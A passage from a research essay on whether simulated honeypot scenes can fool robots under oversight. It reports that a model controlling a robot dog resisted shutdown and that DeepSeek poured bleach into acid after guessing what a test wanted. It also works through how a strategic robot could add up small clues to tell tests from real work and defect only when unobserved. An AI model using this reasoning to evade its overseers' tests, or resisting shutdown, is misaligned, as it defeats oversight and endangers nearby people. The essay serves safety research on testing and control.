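The researchers then searched for unsafe behaviour, using a language model to help select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one generated run, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things.

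These results support using simulation to learn about robots. The generated scenes exposed real faults without putting anyone's hand at risk. But the study describes only a few examples and doesn't report how often such predictions came true. The faults were also failures of understanding, which a policy has no reason to hide. A scene would have to be much more convincing to expose a robot that behaved well only under observation.

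### Newer simulators

Zhang and colleagues tested their scanned scenes on three tasks: packing a plush sloth into a box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They compared four types of policy at several stages of training, in simulation and on a real arm. They also removed parts of the simulator to see which mattered. For comparison, they ran two of the tasks in IsaacLab, a standard physics-based simulator from NVIDIA. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success.

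| Simulator | Plush toy | Rope | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned scene, complete | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour matching | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | not run | 0.237 | 0.649 |

IsaacLab could not simulate a stable grasp of the toy. The complete scanned scene did well on all three tasks, although each success rate came from only 16 to 27 trials. A policy that succeeds in 8 of 16 trials could have a true success rate between about 25% and 75%, so each point is less certain than it looks from the neat correlations.

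In *DreamFAR* (2026), researchers at Amazon and three American universities trained the part of their model that predicts motion entirely on recordings of people steering a two-armed robot, with no internet video. The model produces ten images a second from each of three cameras and can run for minutes. To see how well it predicts real results, they tested an early and a late version of one policy on three tasks: putting plates in a bin, throwing bottles in a bin and folding a T-shirt. They ran each version 32 times per task on the real robot and 32 times in the model.

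Average progress in the real and generated worlds had a correlation of 0.71 over the six points. That is weak evidence, because with so few points the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The model ranked the two policies correctly on two of the three tasks and tended to overstate their progress. In one run, the generated robot reached every stage of folding the shirt 5 to 10 seconds before the real one. The researchers note that they trained the model mostly on successful demonstrations, and say that nobody should deploy a policy based on its results alone.

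Other world models also often show a robot succeeding where the real one failed. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this in entries to a public competition with more than 100 teams. The researchers joined 324,000 short generated segments into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments each, and people scored every episode on whether its result matched the real one and whether the video had visible flaws.

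Ma and colleagues also found that some ordinary measures of video quality tend to be higher for entries that people score lower. Entries with a steadier background, for example, tended to get worse scores from people (a correlation of −0.45), because a model can keep the background perfectly steady by generating a still picture and ignoring everything the robot does.

If a robot's hand didn't go where the robot sent it, the robot would have an obvious clue that the world was generated. Getting a model to respond to the robot's movements was difficult, though. When the researchers fed the movements in by one common method, the generated arm followed the real arm's path barely better than in a model that received no movements (0.162 against 0.158, where higher is better). Drawing the planned hand positions as a picture aligned with the camera image raised the score to 0.353.

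The final GigaWorld-1 model scored 14.9% higher than the best general-purpose video model on an average of six video measures. This does not mean it was 14.9% better at predicting what real robots do, but Ma and colleagues also show that its success rates were closer to real ones than those of three competition entries.

### A good prediction is not a good disguise

A simulator whose success rates correlate perfectly with real ones could still be easy to recognise. Suppose that three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time on real hardware, and 10%, 25% and 40% of the time in a generated world. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking error is zero. But the best policy fails three times as often in the generated world, and a robot that knew its usual success rate could notice the drop.

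A robot could succeed equally often in the generated world and the real one and still be able to tell them apart. Suppose the generated world always blurred the face of a clock on the wall. The blur would not affect how well a robot moved parcels, so the generated world would still score perfectly on every measure of how well it predicts real success. But a robot that had learned about the blur could recognise the generated world immediately.

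If a robot had no way to tell the generated world from the real one, its success rates in the two would have to match, because a difference would be a clue. But matching rates don't prove that the robot can't tell them apart.

A generated world's usefulness for training doesn't show that a robot would mistake it for reality. In *DreamFAR*, people steered a robot inside a generated world, and the recordings were used as extra training data for a policy that puts bags of crisps in a basket. Adding 75 generated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled the policy's progress on the real robot, to 63%. The paper notes that this result doesn't show how much a generated demonstration is worth compared with a real one.

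Current policies already react to visual differences between a simulation and the real world. When Zhang and colleagues left the phone's colours in the scanned scene without matching them to the robot's cameras, the policies pushed the T-block differently, and the correlation fell from 0.915 to 0.529. Nothing suggests that these policies considered whether the scene was real, but a policy that could reason could have used the colour difference as evidence that it was in a simulation.

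The evidence from Ma and colleagues is mixed on whether a robot could learn to spot the flaws in generated video. They asked a general vision-language model to rate the contact, friction and inertia in each video, and its ratings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11) with human scores. Many robot policies are built on such models, so a robot today might well overlook a parcel that slides in an impossible way.

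However, the researchers then trained a fairly small model of the same family on videos that people had scored. It gave the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, using a four-level scale that depended partly on visible flaws. Many of those videos were poor, and better ones would be harder to judge. But the model could learn to detect the flaws, and a robot that trains on both simulated and real recordings gets many examples from which it could learn to tell them apart.

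### Where the imitation fails

Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects remains difficult to generate. In one of the failures they show, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. This matters a great deal at the cabinet, where the robot has to touch small parts such as a latch, a screw or a switch.

Video models can generate soft objects such as cloth and rope without a description of the material, but the timing may be wrong, as it was for the T-shirt that folded too quickly. Springs fitted to a particular rope simulate it better, but they have to be fitted again for the next rope. An overseer who wanted to simulate a warehouse full of padded envelopes and half-empty sacks would therefore have to fit many objects separately.

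**Agreement between cameras.** A robot with several cameras can check whether their views agree. In a one-minute test in *DreamFAR*, a rival model kept the overhead view roughly coherent while the wrist views filled with invented texture. Editing scenes adds another risk. When Choromanski and colleagues changed the overhead image, a second model had to generate the other three views from it. If the overhead image doesn't show the inside of a cabinet, the generated wrist view will show the model's guess, which may not match what the robot saw there last week.

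None of these simulators gives the policy touch or force readings, only images and, in some cases, the positions of the joints or gripper. A robot with sensitive fingertips would detect at once if a switch gave no resistance. Video models don't calculate forces at all. Force readings would be easier to add to the scanned scenes, because their physics engine already calculates how hard the gripper is pressing to determine when it should stop closing.

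**Long episodes.** An eight-hour shift lasts as long as 3,600 of the Veo runs. Ma and colleagues found that general video models drifted over 40 seconds: the viewpoint shifted, objects lost their identity, and some models ended up producing meaningless images. Giving one open model a memory of earlier images cut its score for the last eight seconds from 317 to 122 on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. Even with the memory, the score was three times as high as in the first eight seconds.

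*DreamFAR* uses memory more selectively. Its model looks back at the last five seconds and at no more than eight older images, saved when the robot touches or lets go of something. The paper tests this, with smaller memories, on a task in which a robot puts sauce bottles in a bin, looks away and looks back. With no long-term memory, the model generated an empty bin. With images saved at regular intervals, it generated the wrong bottles. With images saved at moments of contact, it generated the right ones. This is an advance for a one-minute task at one table, but a warehouse robot touches thousands of things in a shift and may return to any of them.

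World models learn from recordings, which mostly show robots doing what people wanted. Ma and colleagues deliberately included many failed attempts in their data, so their model can show a robot spilling its load. It is much less likely that anyone has recorded a robot prying the cover off an emergency-stop circuit. A model can still generate something plausible from general video of people using tools. But a honeypot depends on how the world responds to misbehaviour, and models have the least data on that.

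**Response time.** To produce ten images a second, *DreamFAR* works on 16 images at once, each at a different stage of completion, so the effect of an action appears 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, later. A robot that saw its arm move that long after moving it would have strong evidence that the scene was generated. When the whole robot is simulated, overseers can avoid this by pausing the policy's software until each image is ready, because paused software doesn't register the delay. They can't pause a real robot that is balancing on two legs while its cameras are switched to a generated scene.

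### What a perfect imitation would have to preserve

These faults are reasons to think that a particular simulator would fail, but they don't show that every simulator must. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) work out in *AI in a vat* what would be enough to make detection impossible. The title refers to the philosophers' puzzle of a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that reads its signals and sends back plausible sensations.

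Let $a$ stand for what the agent does and $y$ for what it receives in return, including any reward. The simulation is a perfect imitation if

$$p_{\text{sim}}(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t)=p_{\text{real}}(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t)$$

for every length of time and every sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues call this set of probabilities the agent's interface with the world. If the two sides are equal, whatever the agent observes is just as likely in the simulation as in reality, so no observation can change its estimate of which one it is in. Intelligence doesn't help, because there is nothing to find.

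The proposal requires an overseer to reproduce only what reaches the robot, which weakens Soares's argument from the size of the real world. Rosas and colleagues point out that a simulation for a simple robot need not include the quantum physics of the whole planet, or places the robot can never reach.

They also show how to shrink a simulation without changing the interface. Two hidden states can be merged if every action has the same outcome probabilities in both, and then leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states.

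Suppose a robot can only press a button and watch a lamp. Each press moves a hidden dial to the next of four positions, and after the fourth it returns to the first. The lamp is on at positions 1 and 3 and off at positions 2 and 4. Whether the dial is at 1 or 3, the lamp is on now and will alternate with each press, so an overseer can merge these two positions in a simulation, and likewise 2 and 4. The robot could never distinguish the resulting two-position simulation from the four-position world, however many times it pressed the button.

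But suppose the real dial jams on the hundredth press. The simulation then has to count presses, or the robot will detect it on press 100. If an engineer built the simulation from recordings in which nobody pressed more than 20 times, it would match every recording and still be wrong. This is why requiring a match for "every sequence of actions" is so demanding. The robot in *DreamFAR* receives 14 joint commands ten times a second. Even if each command had only two possible values, there would be about $10^{42}$ possible command sequences in the first second. No collection of recordings can cover them, so a learned model has to extrapolate correctly for nearly everything the robot might do.

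Shrinking the simulation also makes it less useful to the overseers. Suppose position 3 of the dial turns on a heater in another room, where the robot can't sense it. The robot still can't tell the merged simulation from reality, but the simulation treats positions 1 and 3 as the same, so the overseers can't tell whether the robot has started a fire. To judge what a robot has done, they need to track harms the robot would never perceive.

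Rosas and colleagues find a more extreme version of this trade-off. In some worlds, one hidden state behaves like a combination of several others, for example A plus B minus C. Merging cannot remove such a state, but an overseer can drop it by letting the model use negative "probabilities" for hidden states. If the model has a finite number of states, this method can always reduce it to the fewest states that reproduce the interface. The probabilities of what the agent observes are still correct. But the hidden states no longer describe anything that could happen, so nobody can replay the simulated world's history to see where things went wrong.

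Overseers therefore have to choose what a model should do well. Rosas and colleagues also describe the smallest model that an agent could calculate from its own experience, which marks the limit of what it could learn about its world. They propose other methods for reasoning backwards from a bad outcome to the events that led to it. Someone who runs honeypots would probably want that ability more than a small simulation, since the purpose of a honeypot is to understand what the robot did.

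The theory covers only exact imitation, and the researchers leave approximate imitation for later work. This limits how far the theory applies to current simulators, which are all approximate. If overseers merge states that are merely similar, the interface changes slightly, and the theory doesn't predict how long a clever agent would take to notice.

### Which robots could be fooled now

Today's policies are unlikely to consider whether they are in a simulation, so overseers can already use these simulators to find clumsy or careless behaviour if they check the important findings on real robots.

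None of these studies measured whether a capable robot with a reason to be suspicious could tell generated images from real ones. The easiest such robot to fool would be an arm fixed to a table, with a few low-resolution cameras and no sense of touch, moving solid objects for eight to thirty seconds. It might well be fooled if the run began from a true camera image and it had never seen that generator's mistakes. A scanned scene could probably fool it for longer, because the physics engine keeps a record of where things are, but only with objects that someone had scanned and fitted.

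Generated worlds are still far from convincing a humanoid through a full shift, in which it turns round, goes back to places it has been, feels what it touches and keeps its balance. *DreamFAR* works for one type of robot at one type of workstation, and its designers list more varied scenes, other robots and better hands as future work.

Overseers may not need to generate a full shift. They could instead overlay an open door on a working robot's view of a closed cabinet. The generated part would only have to last a few seconds and be consistent across the robot's cameras. The Veo system can nearly do this, but not yet in real time on a walking robot.

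For anything longer, the most promising improvement is probably to combine the two kinds of simulator, with a physics engine tracking where everything is and a learned model making it look real. That would keep parcels from being forgotten and could supply forces as well as images. Someone would still have to enter every object into the physics engine first.

Engineers would also have to measure how easily the simulation can be told apart from reality, rather than compare success rates. They could train the best detector they can on the robot's sensor data from simulation and reality, and see how often it guesses right. If it did no better than chance over the full length of a test, that would be evidence that the simulation passes for reality. If it was right 95% of the time, the data must contain clues, even if success in simulation correlated closely with success in reality, and overseers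 would have to assume that a capable robot could learn those clues too.

Real and generated images would be harder for a detector to tell apart if operators also filtered a working robot's real camera images to match the generated ones. The compression step in *DreamFAR* could do this, because it reduces each image to a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The rebuilt pictures are only 256 by 256 pixels, with a typical error of about 3% to 4% of the full brightness range. Giving real and generated images the same texture would not hide errors in how generated objects move, such as a parcel sliding the wrong way.

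## How quickly does a robot's own experience remove the doubt?

A robot that works eight-hour shifts in a simulated warehouse can gather enough small clues to recognize the simulation, even if no single clue is decisive. Overseers who rely on the robot's doubt therefore need to know how long it lasts, as well as how convincing the warehouse looks in the first minute.

### How small clues add up

The calculation is easiest in odds. A robot that puts the probability of a test at 90% thinks the odds of a test are 9 to 1. Each observation changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is in real work than in a test. If a wheel slip is 1.1 times as probable in real work, the robot should divide the odds of a test by 1.1 when a wheel slips. After $n$ independent observations with ratios $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the odds of a test are

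$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1}{r_1r_2\cdots r_n},$$

where $p_0$ is the robot's starting probability of a test and $p_n$ its final one. The robot has reason to hold back while these odds are above $G/L$, its gain from defecting in real work divided by its loss from failing a test.

The table shows how many observations it takes to bring the probability of a test down from 90%, if every observation favours reality by the same ratio.

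| Ratio in favour of reality | Observations to reach 50% | Observations to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1 | 221 | 683 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 24 | 72 |
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 to 1 | 1 | 3 |

At 1%, doubt restrains only a robot that would lose more than 99 times what it could gain.

Overseers can start from higher odds by running more tests, but a robot can cancel the increase with relatively few extra observations. Ten times as many tests would raise the starting odds from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1. If each observation favours reality by 1.1 to 1, the robot needs only about 24 more to cancel that increase, and at 2 to 1 it needs three or four. Each further tenfold increase in tests would require only the same number of additional observations to cancel.

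In one respect, the table understates how much experience the robot needs, because actual clues can point either way. Suppose a wheel slips on 55% of turns in a real warehouse and on 50% in a simulated one. A slip favours reality by 1.1 to 1, but a turn without a slip favours simulation by about the same amount. In the real warehouse, a robot that starts out 90% sure it is in a simulation would need about 440 turns on average to reach even odds, and about 1,360 to reach 1%.

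Statisticians have studied this kind of accumulation since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed a test for quality control in factories. An inspector judging whether a batch is good or bad examines one item at a time, adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on how often the inspector is willing to make each kind of mistake. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average. A strategic robot could wait in the same way, behaving well until its evidence crossed the limit beyond which it expected to gain more by defecting.

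A robot that waits to defect until it puts the probability of a test at 1% would sometimes defect during a test, because evidence can mislead. But if it weighs its evidence correctly, it will defect in real work about 99 times for each time it defects in a test. Overseers would eventually catch it, though probably much too late.

To weigh evidence correctly, the robot has to know how probable a rattle or a shadow would be in both a real warehouse and a simulated one. A robot that had never seen the overseers' simulator might notice something odd without knowing whether it suggested a real warehouse or a simulated one. Overseers can make the evidence harder to weigh by changing simulators often.

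### Why an hour of video is not 36,000 clues

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, but each image adds almost no evidence to the one before it, because the two show nearly the same shelf in the same light. If the shadow under the shelf looks slightly too natural for a simulation in one image, it will look that way in the next. If each image were instead an independent clue favoring reality by 1.1 to 1, the robot's estimated probability of being in a simulation would fall from 90% to 1% in just over seven seconds.

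In a simple statistical model, each reading has a correlation $\rho$ with the one before it, and $n$ readings are worth roughly

$$n\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.99, an hour of images is worth about 180 independent observations, which at 1.1 to 1 would remove nearly all the doubt. With a correlation of 0.999, it is worth about 18, and the robot would still put the probability of a test at about 62%. The difference between those two correlations is hard to measure but decides whether doubt lasts for minutes or hours.

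Robotics experiments also suggest that longer histories soon stop helping. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a network to estimate changes in a four-legged robot's body from its recent movements. The estimates improved with more history up to about 50 readings, or one second. Beyond that, adding more helped little or made the estimates worse. A likely reason is that the extra readings were redundant, although a network may also have trouble learning from long histories.

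A robot gets new evidence mainly when something changes. A clock face that is always blurred is one clue, however long the robot looks at it. Walking into another aisle, picking up an unfamiliar object or meeting another worker can each provide a new clue.

### Acting and watching

A robot that acts can choose what will change. The standard way to compare possible actions is expected information gain, which measures how much each one should reduce uncertainty:

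$$\text{gain}(a)=H(p)-\mathbb{E}\left[H(p')\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability the robot assigns to being in a test before action $a$, $p'$ is that probability after it sees the result, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible results. The function $H$ measures the robot's uncertainty in bits, from zero when the robot is certain either way to one when it thinks a test is as likely as not.

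A robot that starts at even odds between real and simulated gains 0.0018 bits of information from observing once whether a wheel slips. It gains 0.18 bits, about a hundred times as much, from an action whose usual result occurs in 90% of real cases and 45% of simulated ones. In active perception, a robot moves in order to sense better, for example by turning an object over to see its other side. Roboticists use this to find labels and handles, but the same calculation applies to whether a warehouse is real.

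The overseers' task is also harder when the robot can act. Rosas and colleagues treat an agent that only senses as a special case, in which the simulator needs to reproduce only a single stream of probable readings. For an agent that acts, the simulator must respond correctly to everything the agent might do.

Robots already learn about hidden properties of their surroundings from the results of their own movements. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) tested an influential method, rapid motor adaptation, on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot that walked without a camera. The researchers trained its walking policy in simulation, where the policy received an eight-number summary of hidden conditions such as ground friction, the load on the robot's back and motor strength. That summary isn't available on a real trail, so they trained a second network to estimate it from the last half-second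 of commands and body readings. This works because a leg that slips or carries extra weight doesn't move exactly as the policy commanded.

In one experiment, the researchers wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily plastic sheet. When it began to slip, two of the estimated numbers changed and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot recovered its stride, and it crossed successfully in 90% of runs.

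Kumar and a partly different team then extended the method to two-legged robots in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022), which notes that the estimates can be noisy because a robot's readings may not reveal everything about its conditions. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), researchers have since used transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to bring this sort of adaptation to humanoids.

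Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, give an example of why watching is not enough. A camera can't show how weight is distributed in an uneven bar, but when a robot lifts the bar, its tilt shows which end is heavier and by roughly how much. Their system, SCOUT, has one network that chooses an action and another that predicts its result. Both use the same belief, a list of numbers representing the object's hidden properties. After each attempt, the system adjusts the belief to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual results, then uses the updated belief to choose the next action.

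Li, Geng and colleagues trained SCOUT entirely in simulation and then tried it on a real bar. It needed 1.8 to 2.7 attempts on average to pick the bar up, depending on where the weight was, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 for a version that didn't update its belief. They tested it only on physical uncertainties such as friction and weight, and they have not yet combined it with a vision-language-action model.

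These policies estimate physical quantities, and nobody has shown that any of them also estimates whether the world is real. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) criticises methods like rapid motor adaptation for relying on learned correlations rather than a causal understanding of how the robot and its surroundings behave. Such a policy may even adapt to a flaw in the simulation without treating it as a clue. If a simulated floor has too little friction, the robot walks as it would on a slippery real floor. A more capable robot could consider both explanations, and might suspect a simulation if every floor in the building was slippery in the same way.

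### Policies that already tell the two worlds apart

A policy can distinguish simulation from reality without reasoning about either. Developers often train a policy on a few real demonstrations mixed with many simulated ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm this way to push a T-shaped block to a target. The policy trained on 50 real demonstrations alone succeeded in 10 of 20 real trials, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 19 for the best policy.

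The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a policy's internal activity whether it was handling simulated or real data. In four policies, the probes were right 100% of the time just after the policy had encoded what it saw, and still right 74% to 93% of the time at the last stage before it chose a movement. A network can discard information between those stages, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned that the distinction matters for choosing actions. For example, pushing a block takes slightly different movements when the friction is different.

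*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same on harder tasks, including assembling a nut and hanging up a mug. Good policies represented similar simulated and real scenes in similar ways, but a small classifier could still tell them apart almost perfectly.

For overseers, this is worse than clues that favor one setting by 1.1 to 1. If a robot's clue were right 74% of the time in both settings, it would take about 13 independent observations on average to get from 90% to 1%. At 93% it would take about three, and at 100% just one. The simulators in these studies were built for training rather than deception, so a careful imitation should be harder to detect. A probe also doesn't show that the policy believes anything about its world. But a more capable robot that learned from the same mixture of data would already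 represent the distinction internally and could use it if it had a reason to.

### What builds up over months

Memory lets a robot carry evidence from one shift to the next. If each shift provides only one independent observation worth 1.1 to 1, a robot that remembers every observation goes from 90% to 1% in 72 shifts, or a little over three months of five-day weeks. A robot that forgets everything overnight starts again at 90% every morning, and it also can't count its tests.

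But a robot may have excellent reasons to think it spent last year in a real building and still be unsure whether it is now a simulated copy. In that case, a long history helps mainly by giving the robot more to compare with the present.

Evidence of real physics also can't show that a situation is unstaged. Suppose that, of every 100 open cabinets, 90 are simulated, nine are staged in a real building and one is a genuine mistake. A robot that can't tell them apart puts the probability of a test at 99%. If it then becomes certain that the floor under it is real, the probability falls only to 90%, because nine of the ten physical cabinets are staged. Without the staged cabinets, it would fall to zero. A modest number of physical tests can therefore preserve some doubt after the robot has learned to recognise simulations, unless it also learns to recognise staging.

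A worn robot would have reason to suspect a simulation if its body behaved like new. Li, Ai and colleagues' robot identified a changed range of joint movement or an added load within 0.4 seconds. The researchers imposed the joint changes through the motor controller and did not test gradual wear, but a robot could plausibly sense that too. Overseers can use the same methods to measure the real body before each simulated run, then give the simulated body the same faults. They would need to do this separately for each robot.

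Workers give a robot better evidence about whether its surroundings are real than camera images do, because workers are more independent of each other than images are. One worker might remember a parcel the robot dropped in March, while another complains about a new manager. A simulation would have to keep all these details consistent for months.

A fleet that shares its records can collect in a day the evidence one robot would take months to collect. If 100 robots each contribute one independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1, they have more than the 72 needed to reach 1%. Pooling helps only with questions that have the same answer for every robot, since proof that one robot's warehouse is real doesn't show whether another's is. Records of how past openings turned out would be more useful, because a fleet that could see which open cabinets led to a robot's withdrawal would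 have labelled examples for learning what a test looks like.

### Limiting memory

Overseers could preserve a robot's doubt by erasing part of its memory, but only if each observation is weak evidence. Suppose the robot gets one independent observation every 20 seconds, as it would with ten images a second and a correlation of 0.99 between successive images, and each observation favours reality by 1.1 to 1. With a one-minute memory, the probability it assigns to being in a test would fall from 90% to only about 87%. With ten minutes it would fall to about 34%, and with an hour almost to zero. If each observation favoured reality by 2 to 1, even a one-minute memory would let the probability fall to about 53%.

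How much worse the robot performs depends on which memories the overseers remove. In Kumar and colleagues' simulated trials, the four-legged robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with its half-second of history. A policy trained from the start without the history succeeded 62.4% of the time, a loss of about 11 percentage points. This is a better estimate of the loss than the drop to 52.1% when they switched off the network that used the history, because the original walking policy had learned to depend on that network's estimates.

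To be useful for handling objects, a memory has to last longer. Li, Geng and colleagues also tested SCOUT on simulated doors that looked alike but opened in different ways. A policy that couldn't learn from its failed attempts fully opened 61% of the doors within 20 steps, while SCOUT fully opened 97%. Most people would be annoyed by a robot that kept pushing a door after its failed attempts had shown that it had to pull.

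Half a second of memory contains almost no evidence about whether the world is real, so overseers can safely let a robot keep what it needs for balance. Longer memories contain more evidence, but a warehouse robot needs them to know where it put yesterday's parcels and which aisle is closed. Overseers could keep that information in a database and erase everything else, but a detailed inventory also records the building's history, including its mistakes and repairs, so it could still give the robot evidence.

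### Limiting the senses equally

Lower-resolution cameras and coarser joint readings would also make each observation less informative. If overseers pass real and simulated readings through the same filter, the robot cannot recover the evidence the filter removes, however well it reasons. A filter that weakened the typical clue from 2:1 to 1.1:1 would raise the number of observations needed to reach 1% from 10 to 72.

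This works only if the filter is also on during real work. Suppose overseers blur the camera images in every simulated test to hide the simulation's flaws, but leave them sharp at work because the robot needs to read labels. A sharp image then proves to the robot that it is at work. If overseers leave the images sharp in 1% of tests, a sharp image is still 100 times as likely at work as in a test, so seeing one lowers the robot's probability that it is being tested from 90% to about 8%. Memory limits applied only in tests fail in the same way, since a robot that remembers yesterday can conclude that it isn't being tested. Occasionally blurring images at work doesn't solve the problem either, because the robot can wait for a sharp one.

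Operators therefore have to accept the limitation for as long as the robot is in use. A robot with blurred vision may misread labels, drop more parcels and detect a worker's hand too late.

Making the two worlds look alike can also harm training. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second simulator standing in for the real world. When the two simulators had different physics, removing the visual differences lowered the policy's success, apparently because it could no longer tell which kind of movement was needed. Adding a label that stated which world it was in restored its performance. When the physics matched, removing the visual differences improved performance. Making the worlds look alike therefore avoids this loss only if the simulator also gets friction and contact right, which is harder than matching appearance.

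Lei and colleagues reached a similar result on real robots. Two methods that push a policy to represent simulated and real scenes alike averaged 14.3 successes in 30 trials across three tasks, each at its best mixture of data, compared with 15.3 for ordinary training. When they combined one of these methods with labels marking each scene as simulated or real, the average rose to 21. The most successful training therefore gives the policy the information that the proposal is meant to hide. Overseers could also attach the "real" label to their honeypots, so that the label would not distinguish them from real scenes, but the policy would still have trained on thousands of labelled examples of each world.

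### Controlling the channel

Overseers could instead put a simulator permanently between the robot and its surroundings. *Real-is-Sim* (2025) describes a simulator that can either stay synchronised with a real robot and the objects around it or run alone. In both modes, the policy sends its planned movements to the simulated robot. The system was designed to make simulation more useful to engineers, but if a policy received all its readings from the simulator in both modes, its images would look the same in tests and in real work.

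Some clues would remain. When the simulator is connected to the real world, the system applies small corrective forces to keep the simulated objects aligned with the real ones. An object might therefore shift slightly for no visible reason, which wouldn't happen when the simulator is running alone. Overseers would have to add shifts of matching size and timing to the tests, along with delays, breakdowns and any other effects of the real connection.

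The robot would depend entirely on what the simulator included, so if the tracking system missed a worker stepping into the aisle, the robot would see an empty aisle. An operator could connect an independent safety stop directly to a real sensor, but every unexplained stop would give the robot evidence that something existed outside the simulator. Adding false stops to the tests would restore some doubt but waste some time.

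### Penalising experiments

The remaining reply is to penalise actions whose only purpose is to find out whether the world is real. This could slow a robot down. If deliberate experiments provided clues worth 2 to 1 and ordinary work provided clues worth 1.1 to 1, a robot that gave up experimenting would still reach 1%, but after 72 observations instead of 10.

Ordinary work includes many experiments that nobody would want to forbid. Kumar and colleagues' robot detected oil just by walking, and SCOUT learned where a bar's weight lay by trying to lift it. A careful robot may nudge a box before picking it up, or look twice at a shelf that seems unstable. Penalising these actions would make it clumsier and less cautious, and a strategic robot could still test whether its surroundings were real while doing tasks that required the same movements.

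A penalty could also teach a robot to conceal its checks. Overseers might do better to limit the actions that could cause damage and record the rest without punishing them. If a robot began spending time on checks unrelated to its parcels, that would be an early sign that it mattered to the robot whether its actions were real.

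## Do AI systems act differently when they suspect a test?

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether a robot behaves better when it suspects a test. The available evidence comes from studies of language models. In a few of these, the models controlled a real or simulated robot, and in the rest they handled only text, code or web pages. Nobody has shown that these models pursue long-term aims of their own, so the results are better evidence of how suspicion affects ordinary misbehaviour than of how it would affect a robot that had such aims.

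### Language models in control of robots

The closest study is *SayDo* (Alt, 2026). Alt gave eleven laboratory or kitchen tasks to six language models that accept images. Each instruction was harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous to follow. In one task, the operator asks for everything that needs cooling to go in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is only for reagents. Each task came in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Another language model checked the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

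It found such signs in 19% of the episodes in which a model gave a single answer, but in only 6% of those in which it controlled a robot step by step. Models rarely remarked that the arm was simulated, although its camera images were not photorealistic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that suspected tests most often, wrote more when controlling the simulated arm than when giving a single answer, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the lower rate, at least for that model. But the rates depend on how much of their reasoning the models return. The two GPT models seldom returned any, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, which showed no suspicion on these tasks.

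The temptation itself can make a model suspect a test. In early versions of the benchmark, models that met the hazard at once often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before it. Even with those tasks, DeepSeek suspected a test in 29% of its hazardous episodes with the simulated arm, compared with 14% of matching episodes with no hazard. Overseers who stage an open cabinet should probably let the robot move parcels for a while first and still expect the cabinet to raise some suspicion.

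DeepSeek carried out the dangerous act in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Most of this difference comes from the form of the episode, though suspicion also seems to have made DeepSeek more careful. DeepSeek suspected a test in about half of its chat episodes, and in chat it chose the dangerous act only 3 times in 220, whether or not it suspected a test. If suspicion had made no difference within any of the six forms, the two rates would still have been about 28% and 37%, which accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points. By the same calculation, form accounts for about 8 of 13 points for Kimi K3 and all of a smaller difference for Qwen3.8-27B.

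A model that suspects a test also has to guess what the tester wants. In one episode, DeepSeek was about to mix bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. It reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. The proposal's theory assumes that the agent knows which act will fail the test. A robot that thinks its overseers are measuring obedience or speed might become more dangerous when it suspects a test.

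*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models behaved when controlling a physical two-armed robot and a matching simulation, but did not measure what the models believed. It gave the models harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Six models that set the position of the robot's grippers refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% on hardware. Three models that set the angles of its joints refused 31% of the time in simulation and 41% on hardware. The 31% figure comes from only about 75 trials, so the difference could be chance. The physical trials were also staged, so a model could have recognised that the hardware was real and still known it was being tested.

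In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference may be due to chance. The resistance also may not reflect a desire to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier version of the experiment, without a robot, and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

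### How well language models recognise tests

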